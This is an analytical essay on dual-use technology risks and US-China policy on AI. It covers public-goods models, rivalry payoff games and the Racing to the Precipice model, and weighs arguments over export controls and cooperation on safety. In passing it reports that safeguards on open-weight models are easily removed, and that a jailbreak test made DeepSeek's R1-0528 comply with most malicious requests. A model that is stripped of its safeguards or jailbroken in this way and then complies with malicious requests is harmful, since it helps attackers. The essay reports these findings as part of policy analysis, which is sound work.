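# International Cooperation on Dual-Use Technology Risks and the Costs of Nationalist Restrictions

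## Dual-use technology, shared risks and national restrictions

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. Export officials mostly use the narrower definition. It underlies the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive goods, and CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a think-tank brief on advanced AI, also adopts it. US rules on pathogen research use the broader definition. As CFG notes, they cover work that could harm public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security, whether or not it interests any military. The broader definition suits the study of shared risks better, since an accident in a civilian laboratory can do as much damage as a weapon.

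Enriched uranium is the classic example of a dual-use technology. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and more passes through the same centrifuges can raise this to the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers want. In virus research, the knowledge itself is dual-use. Vaccine designers and disease monitors learn which mutations to watch for from experiments on how a virus passes between hosts, but the same results could help someone create a more contagious strain.

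Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are the newest case, and lawmakers have not agreed on how to classify them. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the programmer who patches them and the intruder who exploits them. A 2023 US executive order applied the term "dual-use" to such general-purpose models, but the European Union's AI Act does not use the term for AI models. In 2024 CFG saw only limited evidence that existing models made dual-use risks much worse, but that judgement is now out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that new cyber abilities have increased the discovery of real vulnerabilities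 in some critical software more than tenfold.

### Why one country's carelessness costs others

Harm from dual-use technology crosses borders through accidents, misuse and onward spread. An accidental outbreak can reach other countries whether it begins in a market or a laboratory. *Cross-Cutting Issues* (Barrett, Jacquet and colleagues, 2006), a set of papers for an international task force on global public goods, recounts how Chinese authorities kept the first SARS outbreak secret. Other countries could not prepare, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. A pathogen that an attacker releases in one country likewise endangers all the others.

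Technology can spread onward to people its maker never dealt with. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues place them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. They warn that once a developer releases the weights, the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly", and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) bases part of its case for treaties on this spread, arguing that domestic regulation falls short because no single jurisdiction can contain the harm.

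A government that counts only its own losses will take too little care, because part of the harm falls on other countries. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 million dollars and prevents 30 million dollars of expected harm, only 6 million of it at home. The world gains a net 20 million dollars, but the government that pays for the measure loses 4 million. Barrett and colleagues expect this problem to shift spending on bioterrorism from preventing attacks to limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines, because each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of prevention and cannot count on the others to stop an attack.

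*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), written by researchers from Western, Chinese and other institutions, applies the same reasoning to AI. Companies and states underinvest in safety when they can benefit from other people's investment. But the paper also points to a difficulty that clean air does not present. Some safety work advances the capabilities of AI systems, and some requires advanced capabilities, so safety methods can themselves be dual-use, and a country that shares them may also be sharing power.

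### Five kinds of national restriction

A national restriction is a limit that a government places on goods, people, data or knowledge crossing its border, for the country's own advantage or safety. The term does not imply that the limit is wise or unwise. Restrictions fall into five kinds, with different stated purposes.

| Restriction | What the government does | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Closing borders to people | Bars or quarantines travellers, as many states did against COVID-19 | Keep a hazard out, or gain time to prepare for it |
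| Banning exports of scarce goods | Stops domestic producers from selling items such as masks or vaccines abroad | Supply the home population first |
| Denying technology to a rival | Refuses to let key equipment or know-how go to a particular country, as with the US controls on AI chips since 2022 | Slow the rival's military or strategic progress |
| Limiting researchers and data | Refuses visas, restricts joint projects, or withholds samples and data sets | Stop sensitive knowledge from leaking |
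| Limiting who may use a product | Permits sale or access only for certain users or purposes | Keep the product from likely misusers while legitimate trade goes on |

Many national restrictions on dual-use technology are export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign buyers or users. When a laboratory gives controlled technology to a foreign national on its own premises, the law treats this as a "deemed export", even though nothing has left the country. Visa policy can serve a similar purpose. In November 2000 the US State Department gave its consular officers a Technology Alert List to help them spot applicants whose studies or jobs involve sensitive fields.

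The effect of a national restriction on other countries depends on its purpose. A border closure is aimed at a hazard and can work without making neighbouring countries less safe. An export ban on vaccines moves a shortage from one population to another. Technology denial is aimed at a country and succeeds only if that country ends up with less than it otherwise would have, which is why the governments that impose it and those it targets describe it so differently. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists "technological blockades" beside geopolitical competition among the trends that affect global cooperation, while a licensing official would describe many of the same measures as non-proliferation. Governments also mix their purposes, and a security rule may protect a domestic industry as well.

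### How separate efforts add up to shared protection

Protection against a cross-border danger is often a public good: one country's safety does not use up another's, and nobody can shut a country out of the benefit. How much a restriction damages that protection depends on how the countries' separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the effort of each country, and X for the protection that all of them enjoy:

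- Total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest participant: X = the smallest of the x's
- Single best effort: X = the largest of the x's

If three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, protection is 16 under the total-effort rule, 2 under the weakest-participant rule and 9 under the best-effort rule. If help from others raises the least careful country's effort from 2 to 4, protection rises to 18 under the total-effort rule and doubles to 4 under the weakest-participant rule, but stays at 9 under the best-effort rule. If the same help went to the strongest country instead, protection under the weakest-participant rule would stay at 2.

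In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett similarly divides global public goods into aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. Repairing the ozone layer depends on total effort, because a tonne of ozone-destroying gas does the same harm wherever a factory emits it. Eradicating a disease depends on the last country that still has cases. Learning how to make a polio vaccine took only one successful programme, and the world now uses vaccines that an American charity paid for.

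According to Hirshleifer's analysis, countries underprovide these goods least under the weakest-participant rule, more under the total-effort rule, and most under the best-effort rule. A country that is the weakest link cannot rely on the others, because its shortfall lowers its own protection. Under the best-effort rule, one country's success is enough, so each can wait for another to act.

Barrett and colleagues are more hopeful about single best efforts when the country that benefits most would gain more than the whole cost, because it will then probably supply the good alone. The United States met that condition for polio vaccines. No government meets it for diseases that afflict only poor countries, and around 2000 about 10 per cent of global health research money went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that fell on the world's poorest people. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*,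 adds that even a country with enough to gain would rather another country paid.

Countries that are the weakest links in a shared effort often lack the means to do their part, as the campaign against smallpox showed. Barrett and colleagues cite estimates that spending about $100 million beyond ordinary disease control saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Yet the campaign nearly failed because some poor countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and other countries' voluntary contributions were meager.

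A single dual-use technology can involve more than one rule. A reliable test for dangerous AI capabilities is a best-effort good, because one laboratory can devise it and everyone can then use it. Keeping dangerous weights off the internet, however, depends on the least careful developer able to train them. A restriction that cuts a country off from tests, vaccines or training can therefore weaken safeguards on which the restricting country itself depends. But if a restriction does stop a careless government from building a dangerous technology, other countries no longer depend on that government to handle it safely.

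### A two-country example

A simple game shows why governments impose restrictions even when doing so leaves all of them worse off. Two countries each hold a good that the other needs. Withholding it gives a country 2 points and takes 3 from the other, whatever the other does, so each has a reason to withhold. If both share, each ends with 0. If both withhold, each gains 2 and loses 3, ending with −1.

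A is better off by 2 if it withholds, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore withhold, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and Barrett and colleagues find the same structure in two countries that pollute a shared lake.

Suppose each government also cares how it stands against the other. It judges an outcome by its own payoff minus w times the other's, where w = 0 means it ignores the rival's payoff and w = 1 means a gain for the rival is as bad as an equal loss of its own. Mutual sharing is still worth 0, and mutual withholding is worth −1 − w(−1) = −(1 − w).

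| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's view at w = 0.5 | A's view at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A withholds | +2 | −3 | +3.5 | +5 |
| Only B withholds | −3 | +2 | −4 | −5 |
| Both withhold | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The perceived loss from mutual withholding is 1 − w, so it shrinks as rivalry grows and reaches zero at w = 1, even though each country's material loss stays the same. Meanwhile, the incentive to withhold alone grows from 2 to 5. At w = 1, anything one side sees as a gain the other sees as a loss, so no bargain can satisfy both.

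*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the same formula to model an AI arms race. Each country values its own AI capability minus its opponent's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". If safety work slows capability, a country that pauses for safety is worse off by its own measure, so all countries cut safety to the minimum.

That conclusion is too strong as a general rule about states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concern for relative position impedes cooperation between two actors, but showed that it matters much less with more than two. To extend the example, suppose three rivals all withhold from one another, and each subtracts w times the average payoff of the other two from its own. If A and B then agree to share, each gains 1 and C gains nothing, so the deal is worth 1 − w/2 to A, which is still a half when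 w = 1. A country that refuses every deal with one rival may fall behind the others.

The model also leaves out repetition, which matters because a country that withholds today can expect the other to withhold tomorrow. If each government shares until the other withholds, and never shares again after that, sharing holds as long as each values the next round's payoff at no less than (2 + 3w)/(3 + 2w) of the present one's. This threshold rises with rivalry, so repetition helps sustain cooperation mainly between mild rivals. The threshold is two thirds with no rivalry, 87.5 per cent at w = 0.5, and 100 per cent at w = 1, which no government that discounts future payoffs can meet.

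The risk of a shared catastrophe changes rivals' incentives, because one side's loss is not the other's gain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety advances at a fixed speed. Once the leader's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At moderate risk, the firms may settle into either, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

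Restraint also requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing, and the two-country example assumes that it can. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Welsh, in *Addressing Collective Action Problems*, a study of lessons for pandemic policy, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union preferred no arms control to arms control without verification. Dual use makes verification harder because a chemical weapons plant can pass for a pharmaceutical one. Restrictions can also make information less reliable. Welsh notes that states may underreport outbreaks to avoid the travel and trade sanctions that follow.

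Finally, the example assumes that sharing doesn't harm the sharer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists reasons a government might doubt this even for safety research: joint work could advance a rival's strategic capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile participant a chance to do damage. If h is the harm a country expects from what it shares, mutual sharing leaves each side at −h. Once h exceeds 1, both do better by withholding, even if neither cares about relative position. Much of the disagreement over restrictions is about the size of h.

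There are three competing views on when restrictions are worth their drawbacks. The first is that the leading country should keep its technological lead and deny rivals the means to catch up. The second is that rivals should work together on safety while competing elsewhere. The third is that countries should get access to products in return for sharing samples, data and knowledge. These views differ on six questions: whether closing borders keeps out a shared danger, whether export bans protect the countries that impose them, whether technology embargoes slow a rival and with what drawbacks, whether limits on researchers weaken the study of risks, whether export controls help or hinder agreement on AI risks, and which lessons of the pandemic apply to AI.

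## The case for keeping a technological lead

Around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the AI company Anthropic, a former White House official and the US Treasury Secretary each argued that the United States should stay well ahead of China in AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sketches two futures in *2028* (2026). In one, Washington tightens its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other it does not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who had led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, recommended a narrow dialogue on safety combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC (2026) that Washington could have such discussions with China "because we are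 in the lead".

The lead was shorter than its advocates wanted. McGuire estimated it at eight months and thought that much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's summer 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated six to nine months and OpenAI's Sasha Baker about six.

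McGuire and Anthropic would extend the lead mainly by controlling AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run large models. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have the talent, energy and data they need but too few chips. It says they keep up by smuggling chips or renting them in data centres outside China, and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. As Domino Theory pointed out, Bessent did not say what part export controls play in the lead, and in January his own government had approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. A government can also try to stay ahead by moving faster.

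Supporters expect a technological lead to keep dangerous capabilities from a rival, give the leader time for safety work, bring the rival into negotiations, and leave the leader with something to trade. These expectations rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from a rival

Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party will use powerful AI to automate repression at home and to strengthen its army and its hackers. Its main example is its own model Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, and the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it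 to break further into critical American infrastructure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

Terrorists and criminals are a separate worry because they can use the open-weight models that Chinese developers often release with weak safeguards. Anthropic cites a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, under a common jailbreaking technique, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. The further such models trail the frontier, the longer new dangerous abilities take to reach anyone who wants them.

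The case for keeping a lead depends on three assumptions: that the Chinese government would misuse the technology, that the United States controls an input China can't replace soon, and that new capabilities turn into power quickly. Anthropic expects armies to field new capabilities in "weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this timeline in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He notes that electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. That precedent fits supply chains better than hacking, where one small unit can start using a new model without reorganising anything around it.

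Even if all three premises hold, denial only delays a rival. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubted that controls could gain more than a few years, because China would eventually build its own chips. Chhabra warned that a rival six to nine months behind can still become dangerous once its models pass certain absolute thresholds. The value of denial therefore depends largely on what the leader does with the delay.

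### Buying time for safety

Amodei argues that the delay gives democracies "a buffer that they can 'spend' on building powerful AI more carefully". He sees no way to persuade authoritarian governments to agree to slow down, because AI is so valuable to them and there is no means of enforcing an agreement. Anthropic says that in a close race, companies on both sides rush out products without prudent testing, and governments hold back from regulating them for fear of falling behind.

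In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a model to show when a lead makes a race safer. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so going from complete safety to no precautions adds 1 to a team's score. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

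A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the top team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), and the highest safety level that meets this condition is the equilibrium:

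s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is greater than e

Anthropic's argument, in simplified form, is that a larger lead makes disaster less likely. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance.

The model, however, measures the lead relative to what a team gains by dropping all its precautions, not in months. If dropping them saved a lab one year, a 12-month lead would allow complete safety even at maximum enmity. If it saved three years, the same lead would leave a two-in-three chance of disaster. Neither Anthropic nor McGuire estimates this saving, so it is hard to know how much caution a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow.

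In this model, enmity affects safety as much as the lead does. With a lead of 0.4, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety level, from 0.8 to 0.4. A policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves safety unchanged. Technology denial can easily raise both, and it improves safety only if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies and merging rival teams into joint projects.

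Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. For two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

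When capabilities are public, a leader cuts its precautions whenever it sees a rival close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut precautions, and they seldom win if capabilities vary widely. In the bottom row, capabilities vary little, so cutting precautions matters more than capability, and public knowledge is safer than private. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy always makes restraint harder, but their firms can respond to one another over time, while the teams here choose only once.

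Ding cites this model to question whether a large American lead would be safer. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, and in the model a larger lead is safer. His claim that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation has better support, because enmity matters so much in the model.

### Would the leader spend its lead on caution?

The leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety because it gains no more from winning by a wide margin than from winning narrowly. Real governments and companies do value a wider margin. Chhabra said that a lead of around 18 months would be "even better" for national security than six to nine. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that nobody is giving up much of it for safety. Each month of caution also takes a month off the lead that is supposed to deny China capabilities and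 bring it into negotiations. Amodei tries to preserve both caution and the lead by asking democracies to slow down only slightly and still "comfortably beat the autocracies".

Competition at home is a bigger difficulty, because the closest rival of a leading American lab is another American lab. Bessent told CNBC in May that Anthropic had just made a large jump in capability and that he expected similar ones from OpenAI and Google within months. In the model's terms, Δ for each company is its lead over the next company, and keeping chips from China does not widen that lead. Amodei accepts that the domestic race needs its own remedy, a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation, but he reports that US policymakers have largely rejected the regulation Anthropic supports. Bessent described the companies' safety work with the government as entirely voluntary and said that he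 did not want to stifle innovation. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said he hoped to stay ahead while guarding against the dangers of America's own systems, but that "it may be futile".

Some evidence suggests that a leader will use its time well. Anthropic initially held Mythos Preview back from general release, and its partners used the delay to repair their software. Delaying the release of a finished model is a smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing the development of the next one. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Anthropic said in June 2026 that slowing development "would likely be a good thing" but that a pause would be extremely hard to enforce. It addressed its call to the world's major labs together, so it evidently did not think its lead over China allowed it to slow down alone.

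### Leverage over a rival that is behind

A lead might also make an agreement with China more likely. Anthropic holds that the prospects for engagement on safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", and McGuire gives a possible reason. In his view, the Chinese government worries more about falling behind than about terrorists getting hold of dangerous models, so while it believes it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that makes catching up harder. If the gap were wide and growing, and American AI threatened China's security, Beijing would accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the United States. It would also comply with them, because it would expect superior American models to detect cheating and help Washington punish it.

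McGuire considers two other ways to change China's mind. The United States could loosen its controls and trust China to act in good faith, which he thinks reckless. Or it could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing of substance before that crisis, but within nine months of it the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a limited ban on nuclear tests. McGuire doesn't want to depend on a near-disaster to change China's mind.

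Some of McGuire's own evidence weakens his argument. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. People who believe this would be especially suspicious of a treaty offered by a country far ahead of them. McGuire's argument also gives the stronger side little reason to limit itself, though it explains why the weaker side would sign. Bessent expected to set American best practices and values and "then roll those out to the world", and did not mention mutual limits.

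Amodei has proposed a different kind of leverage, in which a coalition of democracies would share chips among its members and deny them to everyone else. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally all of them would. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China could not join without changing how it governs.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, makes the most direct objection. Domino Theory quotes him as arguing that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". The Chinese reaction to Anthropic's paper supports his argument, at least in tone. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised the company for recommending tougher measures instead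 of dialogue.

McGuire would reply that there was little goodwill to lose. At the only earlier official talks, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. China did agree to a new dialogue in May 2026 with most of the controls still in place, so denying China chips does not rule out talks. But Washington had already relaxed its rules on the H200 chip by then, so the agreement does not show that pressure led to the talks.

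### Keeping something to trade

Export controls might also be useful as a concession. A government that keeps them until negotiations can offer to lift them as part of a treaty, just as states disarm under an arms control agreement rather than before it. This works only if China still wants American chips by then and the United States is willing to sell them.

If China will eventually make its own chips, as Amodei expects, the first condition weakens with time because the concession loses value every year. The expert comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Wired-Gov, 2026) adds that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

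Many supporters of the controls reject the second condition. McGuire wants any dialogue to exclude export controls. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) urges Washington to refuse any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls the controls "an act of aggression", is more willing to trade them, according to Domino Theory. If Washington will never ease the controls, it cannot use them to win commitments, so those who would refuse every such deal have to defend the controls on other grounds.

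### The interests of a company that recommends controls

Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs whose access to chips and models it wants to restrict. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that the company published its paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If Washington stops distillation, Anthropic wins its national security argument and also benefits commercially.

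Yao Xu and Guo Borui develop this objection in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argue that the compulsory testing Amodei favours would cost Anthropic little, since it already does such testing, but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Amodei had answered an earlier version of the objection by saying that harming start-ups would make no sense, because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. That reply does not cover Chinese competitors, whom the company openly wants to hold back.

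Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to check its figures, especially its estimates of how much Chinese labs have gained from distillation, but it does not make the argument wrong. McGuire reaches much the same conclusion from outside the industry. A company that asks for controls also cannot decide how the government applies them. On 12 June 2026, a day after Amodei's essay called for tighter controls on chips, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Yao and Guo report that the company could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers.

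## The case for working with rivals on safety

McGuire called for both "maximum pressure" on China and a narrow dialogue on safety, so even firm supporters of a technological lead see some use in talks. Brundage and Werner (2025) expect more from talks because they expect less from the lead. In *America First Meets Safety First*, they argue that export controls have slowed China but are "only postponing the inevitable". China already has the engineers, they reason, and Washington can't keep computing power from it forever. Ten times the computing power also gives much less than ten times the performance. If both countries are going to have dangerous systems, each has a stake in how well the other handles them.

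Brundage and Werner therefore favor competing and cooperating with rivals at the same time, as Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. People who share this view disagree about the export controls. Some would trade them for a safety agreement, while others would keep them out of the talks. The right choice depends largely on whether a government will make its AI safer in its own interest or only if it gets something in return.

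### Chips in exchange for limits on open models

Sebastian Mallaby supported the chip controls in a newspaper essay in January 2023. He began to doubt them two years later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, and a trip to China in March 2026 added to his doubts. He told The Wire China that friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect little interest in safety there, but that in about 30 conversations over eight days, people kept raising the subject unprompted. Most of them worked at companies or research institutes. His translator warned him that the Communist Party wanted to do little but accelerate.

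Mallaby distinguishes the danger of war between superpowers from the danger that criminals or terrorists get hold of the technology. With nuclear weapons, deterrence prevented a superpower war during the Cold War, and governments dealt with the second danger through international inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He thinks Washington has concentrated on the first danger and neglected the second. Chinese labs are less than a year behind American ones and usually release their models' weights, so anyone might soon be able to download a model that hacks as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI cut off attackers in Mexico who were using Claude and ChatGPT, but nobody can cut off attackers who run a model on their own computers.

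Mallaby proposes that the US and Chinese governments both review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and that neither allow the models' weights to be released openly. Other countries would have to go along, because none has a complete AI supply chain of its own. He would not drop the chip controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin with them in place. But in a June 2026 interview, which the Council on Foreign Relations released as *The AI Trilemma*, he said he would ease the controls somewhat if that got China to join an agreement against proliferation.

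The Wire China's interviewer asked Mallaby why the United States should negotiate for something China might do anyway. One Chinese chief executive had told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how much longer his company could keep its models open. Mallaby agreed that Beijing would probably restrict a Mythos-like model at home, but thought it might still let companies release the weights abroad, where others would suffer the damage. If so, the United States would be making concessions only for the part of the restriction that protects people outside China.

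Extra chips would also help Chinese labs reach dangerous capabilities sooner, so the trade lowers the risk only if China keeps its promise. A single release of weights would break that promise irreversibly, so there is reason to hand over the chips in stages. Mallaby worries less than McGuire about a stronger China. He suggests that parity could be stabilising, because the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly. That is a single case, and it is a poor guide to hacking, since states with similar abilities already hack one another.

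Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard expert on treaties, raised another objection with Mallaby. A warhead looks nothing like a power reactor, but the same AI model can do harmless and harmful work, so negotiators would find it hard to define what a treaty forbids. Mallaby's plan avoids part of this problem by regulating the release of models rather than each use of them. The two governments would still have to agree on which models are dangerous enough to regulate.

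McGuire rejects the premise that China would have been a willing partner. In a debate on Mallaby's podcast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, Mallaby argued that the Biden administration gave up China's help against terrorists and rogue states by making it the enemy in 2022. McGuire replied that officials had considered joint management and judged it "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage. He also expected the chip controls to hurt China more over time. He estimated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. If he is right, the United States can ask for more in return for its chips by waiting, but it will have to accept less if Chinese labs keep finding ways around the shortage.

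### What Chinese scholars and officials object to

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI. But in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) objects to treating China "exclusively as a strategic rival". As AI systems become more autonomous, she argues, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack, and a government that already expects hostility may retaliate against an accident. If each side sees every advance by the other as a threat, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult when both need it most.

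Xiao proposes more expert meetings, better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures on military AI. She lists export controls among the signs of Washington's turn towards rivalry, but she doesn't make lifting them a condition for any of her proposals.

Chinese officials attack the controls more directly. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Xie Feng* in 2023, Xie, the ambassador to Washington, compared the limits on chipmaking equipment to forcing an opponent to race in outdated swimwear. In June 2026 Mao Ning of the foreign ministry called for a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development", according to Global Times' *‘AI should not be owned by major countries’* (2026). Ministry spokesman Lin Jian condemned technological blockades the next month, according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade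 in AI* (2026). By September Xie was urging Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and to install "guardrails and brakes" jointly with China, according to an interview summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

These officials tie cooperation to equal treatment, which could mean an equal say in safety rules or equal access to chips. The United States could give China an equal say at little risk to its own lead, but equal access to chips would reduce that lead. A country short of chips also has reason to demand them whether or not it cares about safety. The ministry's call for "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in relations with Washington, reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), covers both meanings.

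China's conduct at home is better evidence of its intentions than its diplomats' appeals. In September 2026 the authorities published the third version of a national AI safety framework, with a revised list of risks and recommended countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety also rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a Jewish World Review column. Both facts suggest that some safety work will go ahead even if China gets nothing in exchange, though neither proves that Beijing would accept a limit that reduced its capability.

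### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces the risks from its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The most important decisions are then domestic, but talks help by improving both countries' methods and showing each what the other is doing.

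Sheehan rejects any bargaining over chips. Making advanced AI safe takes long, determined work, and he doubts a government will do it well as a "half-hearted concession" to a foreign power. If Chinese officials want to discuss only loosening chip controls, he would walk away.

Such talks could give a government reason to adopt the safety measure described earlier without a promise from the other side. The measure costs the government 10 million dollars but prevents only 6 million of harm at home. If American and Chinese specialists exchange methods and the cost drops to 5 million, the government gains 1 million by acting alone. The talks might instead persuade it that the measure would prevent 12 million of harm at home, which would justify even the original cost.

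The United States and China could learn from each other. American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models, including tests for whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control, while China has more experience with regulation. Over four years, Chinese regulators have built a system of compulsory registration, testing and technical standards, and Sheehan says they did so without dramatically slowing innovation. He doesn't want the United States to copy the censorship that comes with it.

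Knowing more about each other should also make the race less dangerous. Without information, Sheehan argues, leaders on each side will assume the other has abandoned safety to get ahead. Specialists can usually tell after a few hours of detailed questions whether the other side has thought hard about a problem, so he doesn't ask the Americans to simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously".

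Cooperation calls for care because teams in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues took more risks in many cases when they knew one another's capabilities. Sheehan wants to exchange knowledge of safeguards rather than capabilities, but sharing test results could easily reveal both. It is safer to discuss how a lab tests its models than how well they scored.

### An exchange without negotiation

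Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would further limit what officials discuss. They want government specialists to meet regularly and compare how they assess and reduce a short list of dangers. The list covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could cripple critical infrastructure. They exclude mutual limits on AI development, which McGuire hopes for eventually, and the agreed "red lines" that Paul Triolo suggests. Red lines could come later, once a long exchange has restored some trust.

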